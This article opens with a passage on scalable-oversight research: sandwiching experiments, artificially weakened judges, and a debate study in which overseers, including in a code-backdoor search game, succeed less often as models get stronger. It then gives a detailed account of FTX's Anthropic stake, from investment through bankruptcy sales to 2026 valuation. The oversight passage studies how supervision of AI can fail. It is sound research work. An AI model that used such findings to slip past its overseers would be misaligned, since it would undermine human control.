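Sandwiching needs experts who are clearly better than the model. In 2022, the estimated expert score was 24 points above the model's best score on MMLU and 27 points above it on QuALITY. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had passed the expert estimate on MMLU and outscored scientists with PhDs on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Repeating the Anthropic experiment on MMLU with a leading model of 2026 would show very little.

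The design fails in two ways at that point. If the experts and the model disagree, the experts may be wrong, so they can no longer settle whether the supervision worked. And non-experts will usually score best by copying the model, so a high score doesn't show that they can catch its mistakes.

One answer is to choose harder tasks. The software task in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* is a good example, because however much the model knows about software, the user can't fully spell out what they want or check the finished document. The study also measures success by comparing non-expert with expert supervision, which Anthropic's answer keys did not allow. But harder tasks only postpone the problem if models later outperform the experts on those too.

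The other answer is to weaken the judges artificially, by hiding the text from them, as Michael and Khan did, or by using a less capable model as the judge. Researchers can then keep the gap as large as they like and still know the correct answers. But the gap may be of the wrong kind. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that having more information is only one way a future model might be stronger than its supervisors. Software can verify quotations for a judge who can't see the story, but there is no such simple check for a long argument that the judge can't follow.

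Weakened judges are still useful for measuring how oversight changes as the gap between the overseer and the model grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured this in four games between models, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. Debate held up best, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as the model it oversaw became stronger. A method may therefore need to work by a wide margin on today's models if it is to work on stronger ones.

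## What happened to FTX's stake in Anthropic?

FTX filed for bankruptcy a week after Anthropic posted the sandwiching paper. FTX had paid $500 million for its Anthropic shares, and the administrators who took over the company sold them in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. At the end of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, in November 2026, the same shares would have been worth about $43 billion.

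### The investment

Anthropic says its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million. The next year, Bankman-Fried led its $580 million Series B round and supplied $500 million of it, or 86%.

Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the crypto publication Decrypt, dates Sam Bankman-Fried's commitment to October 2021. The money came through an entity linked to Alameda Research, his trading firm, and converted into about 44.5 million preferred shares in the 2022 round. This is probably why some accounts date the investment to late 2021 and others to April 2022. Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, puts the stake at 13.56%. At the price he paid, the whole company was worth about $3.7 billion, although it had around 40 employees and no product to sell.

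The round's smaller investors included Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Jaan Tallinn, who had backed Anthropic in 2021, invested again.

Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same circles and shared a concern about the dangers of powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances introduced them soon after Amodei left OpenAI, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, a Fortune article that draws on New York Times reporting. Amodei similarly described him to Kantrowitz as an investor who was optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety. Safety may not have been Bankman-Fried's only motive, since he was making many other investments at the time, and a large stake in a young company run by the people behind GPT-3 was an attractive bet for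 anyone who expected AI to improve quickly.

Amodei also told Kantrowitz that he had seen enough red flags to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. He said this in 2025, long after a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so hindsight may have shaped his memory of having doubts. It can't explain the terms of the shares, though, because the parties agreed them at the time of the deal. Anthropic still took the money and named Bankman-Fried as the leader of the round. Amodei said Bankman-Fried's behaviour turned out to be far "more extreme and bad than I ever imagined".

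### The collapse

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. The run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts. On 11 November FTX filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. Administrators replaced Bankman-Fried and took charge of everything the FTX companies owned, known as the FTX estate.

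The bankruptcy did little immediate harm to Anthropic's finances, because FTX had already paid for its shares and Anthropic had no loan to repay. The shares passed to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which would eventually have to sell them. They carried no votes, so the buyer would get no say in how Anthropic was run.

Outsiders didn't know this at the time. In *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter noted that the answer depended on Anthropic's governing documents, which were not public. The commenter said that the shares might have no votes and that there might be limits on who could buy them, and guessed that the estate would find it very hard to recover close to the full price.

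But Anthropic had lost its richest backer when it needed far more money for computing power. Google supplied some of that money. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Google had invested about $300 million in late 2022 for a stake of around 10%, while Bloomberg put the sum at almost $400 million. The investment came within a few months of the FTX collapse, possibly weeks.

### Customers' money

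Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023 dealt with where the $500 million had come from. Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, had traced customers' deposits through FTX with a team from the consulting firm Brattle Group. By his analysis, FTX had been short of money since at least 2021, and at the worst point it had $2 billion on hand against more than $11 billion in customer deposits. When prosecutors asked him about several investments, including Anthropic, he said the money "must have come from customer funds".

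By then the shares had become valuable. Amazon had announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and people had begun to wonder whether FTX's stake might help repay its customers. On 8 October prosecutors wrote to the judge, Lewis Kaplan, in U.S. Government's *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), asking him to exclude evidence of such investments' current value from the trial. Blockworks' *Could FTX's Anthropic investment recoup lost billions?* reported their argument that the value of the Anthropic shares was relevant only to whether customers would get their money back, not to whether Bankman-Fried had defrauded them.

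The defence replied that the prosecution had itself made the quality of the investments an issue. Prosecutors had portrayed Bankman-Fried as reckless and questioned Ellison about how he weighed risks against possible gains. According to Blockworks' *SBF defense petitions court to let them bring up Anthropic investment*, his lawyers argued that the jury should therefore hear how much Anthropic had risen in value.

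Kaplan sided with the prosecutors, as CoinGape's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit* reported. The defence had a point about fairness, since a jury that hears about bad investments may assume there were no good ones. But someone who takes customers' money by deceit has defrauded them even if he invests it well, and the jury might easily have forgotten that after hearing that the shares had risen sharply. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

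### Could the estate have demanded the money back?

If customers' money paid for the shares, the estate might have tried to get that money back from Anthropic, which lawyers call a clawback. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets an estate recover certain payments that the bankrupt company made in the two years before its filing. Anthropic did not exist before January 2021, so anything it received from FTX fell within that period.

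Section 548 applies if the company made the payment intending to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. The estate could have made a serious case for fraudulent intent, given the conviction, and Easton's analysis would have helped it show that FTX was already insolvent.

But Anthropic would have had a good defence. Under the same section, someone who received a payment in good faith can keep it to the extent that they gave value in exchange, and Anthropic had given FTX 13.56% of the company. Proving that the shares were worth $500 million in 2021 is harder, because several of the other buyers worked for Bankman-Fried. Tallinn, who bought in the same round, did not.

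The estate's lawyers would surely have asked Amodei about the red flags he had seen, since a recipient who has reason to suspect fraud may not count as acting in good faith. But a person can think someone unsuitable for a board without suspecting him of theft. Professional investors had missed the fraud too. Sequoia Capital and SoftBank both invested in FTX, which was worth $32 billion at its peak, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

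The estate did pursue other recipients of Bankman-Fried's money. In 2023 it sued the investment firm K5, which also came up in Easton's testimony, for about $700 million. It had much less reason to sue Anthropic. It could not expect to keep the shares and also recover their price, and once Amazon had invested, the shares were clearly worth more than $500 million, so a successful clawback would have cost the creditors money.

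### The sales of 2024

The estate began looking for a buyer in 2023 but paused the sale that June, Bloomberg reported. The delay helped the estate, because Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic three months later.

In February 2024 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell the stake. A group of FTX customers objected, citing Easton's testimony that the $500 million had come from customers' deposits. They also complained that the estate had not explained how it would keep the proceeds separate until the court decided who had the best claim to them. The judge allowed the sale that month.

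The estate filed details of the first sale on 22 March. It was selling about 29.5 million shares, two thirds of its holding, for $884 million, or about $30 each. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* lists some of the largest buyers:

| Buyer | Amount paid |
|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company | nearly $500 million |
| Jane Street | nearly $100 million |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | over $44 million |

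ATIC is connected to Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. Jane Street is the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job. The Ford Foundation also bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares, according to Grigera Naón.

CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. Anthropic evidently had some influence over who bought the shares, but it did not object to foreign governments in general, since a fund tied to one of Saudi Arabia's neighbours bought more than half of the shares in the first sale.

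The estate sold its remaining 15 million shares later that year for about $450 million, again at roughly $30 each. The two sales brought in about $1.34 billion, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. The estate had already told the court that it expected to repay customers in full, partly because of the Anthropic shares.

### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that they closed that day at $97.17, up from the initial offering price of $83. At the closing price, the estate's 44.54 million shares would be worth $4.3 billion, a tenth of the $43.3 billion that Basis Desk reports.

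The missing factor of ten comes from a stock split, in which a company replaces each share with several new ones. Anthropic disclosed the split in October 2026, the month it filed for its listing. 东方财富网 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, published the company's statement that it had split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on 17 September. If each of FTX's preferred shares would otherwise have converted into one ordinary share, the stake would now be 445.4 million shares, worth $43.3 billion at $97.17 each.

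The company's total number of shares supports this. The valuation reported in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) implies about 13.4 billion shares, of which 445.4 million would be 3.3%. Without the split, FTX's former holding would be only 0.33% of the company, less than a twentieth of its share in early 2024, which is hard to believe.

The table follows the same 44.54 million shares from purchase to listing, with all prices given per share before the split.

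| | Price per share | Value of the stake | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, 2021–22 | $11 | $500 million | 13.56% |
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $30 | $1.34 billion | about 7.8% |
| Initial offering, November 2026 | $830 | $37.0 billion | – |
| First-day close, November 2026 | $972 | $43.3 billion | about 3.3% |

The last column falls because of dilution. If you own 8 of a company's 100 shares and it sells 100 new ones to other investors, your 8 shares are now only 4% of the company. Your stake may still be worth more than before, because the company has the new investors' money and may be worth much more. A share split doesn't dilute anyone, because everyone's holding grows in the same proportion. Adjusted for the split, Anthropic's share count more than doubled between early 2024 and the listing.

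Some much larger estimates ignore this. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied the 7.84% that FTX held in early 2024 by a valuation of $1.5 trillion that investors were discussing in October 2026. The article acknowledges that its figure ignores later dilution, but the headline doesn't. Another estimate, of about $75 billion, applies the same percentage to a valuation of just under $1 trillion. Even at the actual first-day value of $1.3 trillion, this method would give $102 billion, more than twice the correct figure. To keep 7.84% of Anthropic, the estate would have had to buy new shares in every later round with money it owed to creditors.

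Grigera Naón's article makes a different mistake in reporting that Jane Street spent $1.34 billion on the shares and stood to make about $35 billion. All the buyers together paid $1.34 billion across both sales. The $35 billion is roughly what the whole stake would have been worth at $78 a share, the top of the price range proposed in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Jane Street spent $100 million in the March sale and got about 3.3 million shares. If Jane Street and ATIC kept all their shares, Jane Street's were worth about $3.2 billion after the first day of trading and ATIC's about $16 billion.

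### Should the estate have waited?

Bankman-Fried thinks the administrators were wrong to sell, and he complained about it in a New York Times interview in November 2026, days before the listing. The estate gave up about $42 billion by selling, and by that measure the sale was one of the most expensive in bankruptcy history.

But the administrators could not have known that in 2024. They sold at a price that valued Anthropic at about $17 billion, and the buyers were professional investors who could have offered more if they had foreseen a company worth $1.3 trillion. Customers had been waiting for their money since November 2022. Keeping the shares would have meant gambling other people's money on one start-up, which is close to what FTX had done to its customers.

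How bad the estate's other sales look depends on when they are judged. In 2023 it sold a stake in Anysphere, a software company, for $200,000, the same amount FTX had paid. SpaceX has since reportedly agreed to buy Anysphere at a valuation of $60 billion. In 2024 the estate also sold at least 25 million tokens of the cryptocurrency Solana for around $64 each. That looked like a terrible mistake in January 2025, when the price reached $293, but by 20 November 2026 it was back below $69, so keeping the tokens until then would have made the estate almost nothing, while keeping its Anthropic stake would have made it a fortune.

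It is also unclear who would have received the $42 billion. In a Chapter 11 case, any money left after creditors are paid in full normally goes to the company's shareholders, and FTX's largest shareholder was Bankman-Fried. He would have struggled to collect, because the criminal court had ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Still, customers would have borne most of the risk of waiting, and much of the gain might have gone to others.

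A more reasonable complaint is that the estate sold everything. The 15 million shares from the second sale would have been worth about $14.6 billion at the first-day close. Keeping them, however, would have left the estate with about $450 million less in cash when it was counting on the Anthropic shares to help repay customers in full. The administrators might have offered creditors a choice between cash and shares, so that only those who wanted the risk took it. But those creditors would have received shares in a private company, with restrictions on transferring them and no easy way to sell.
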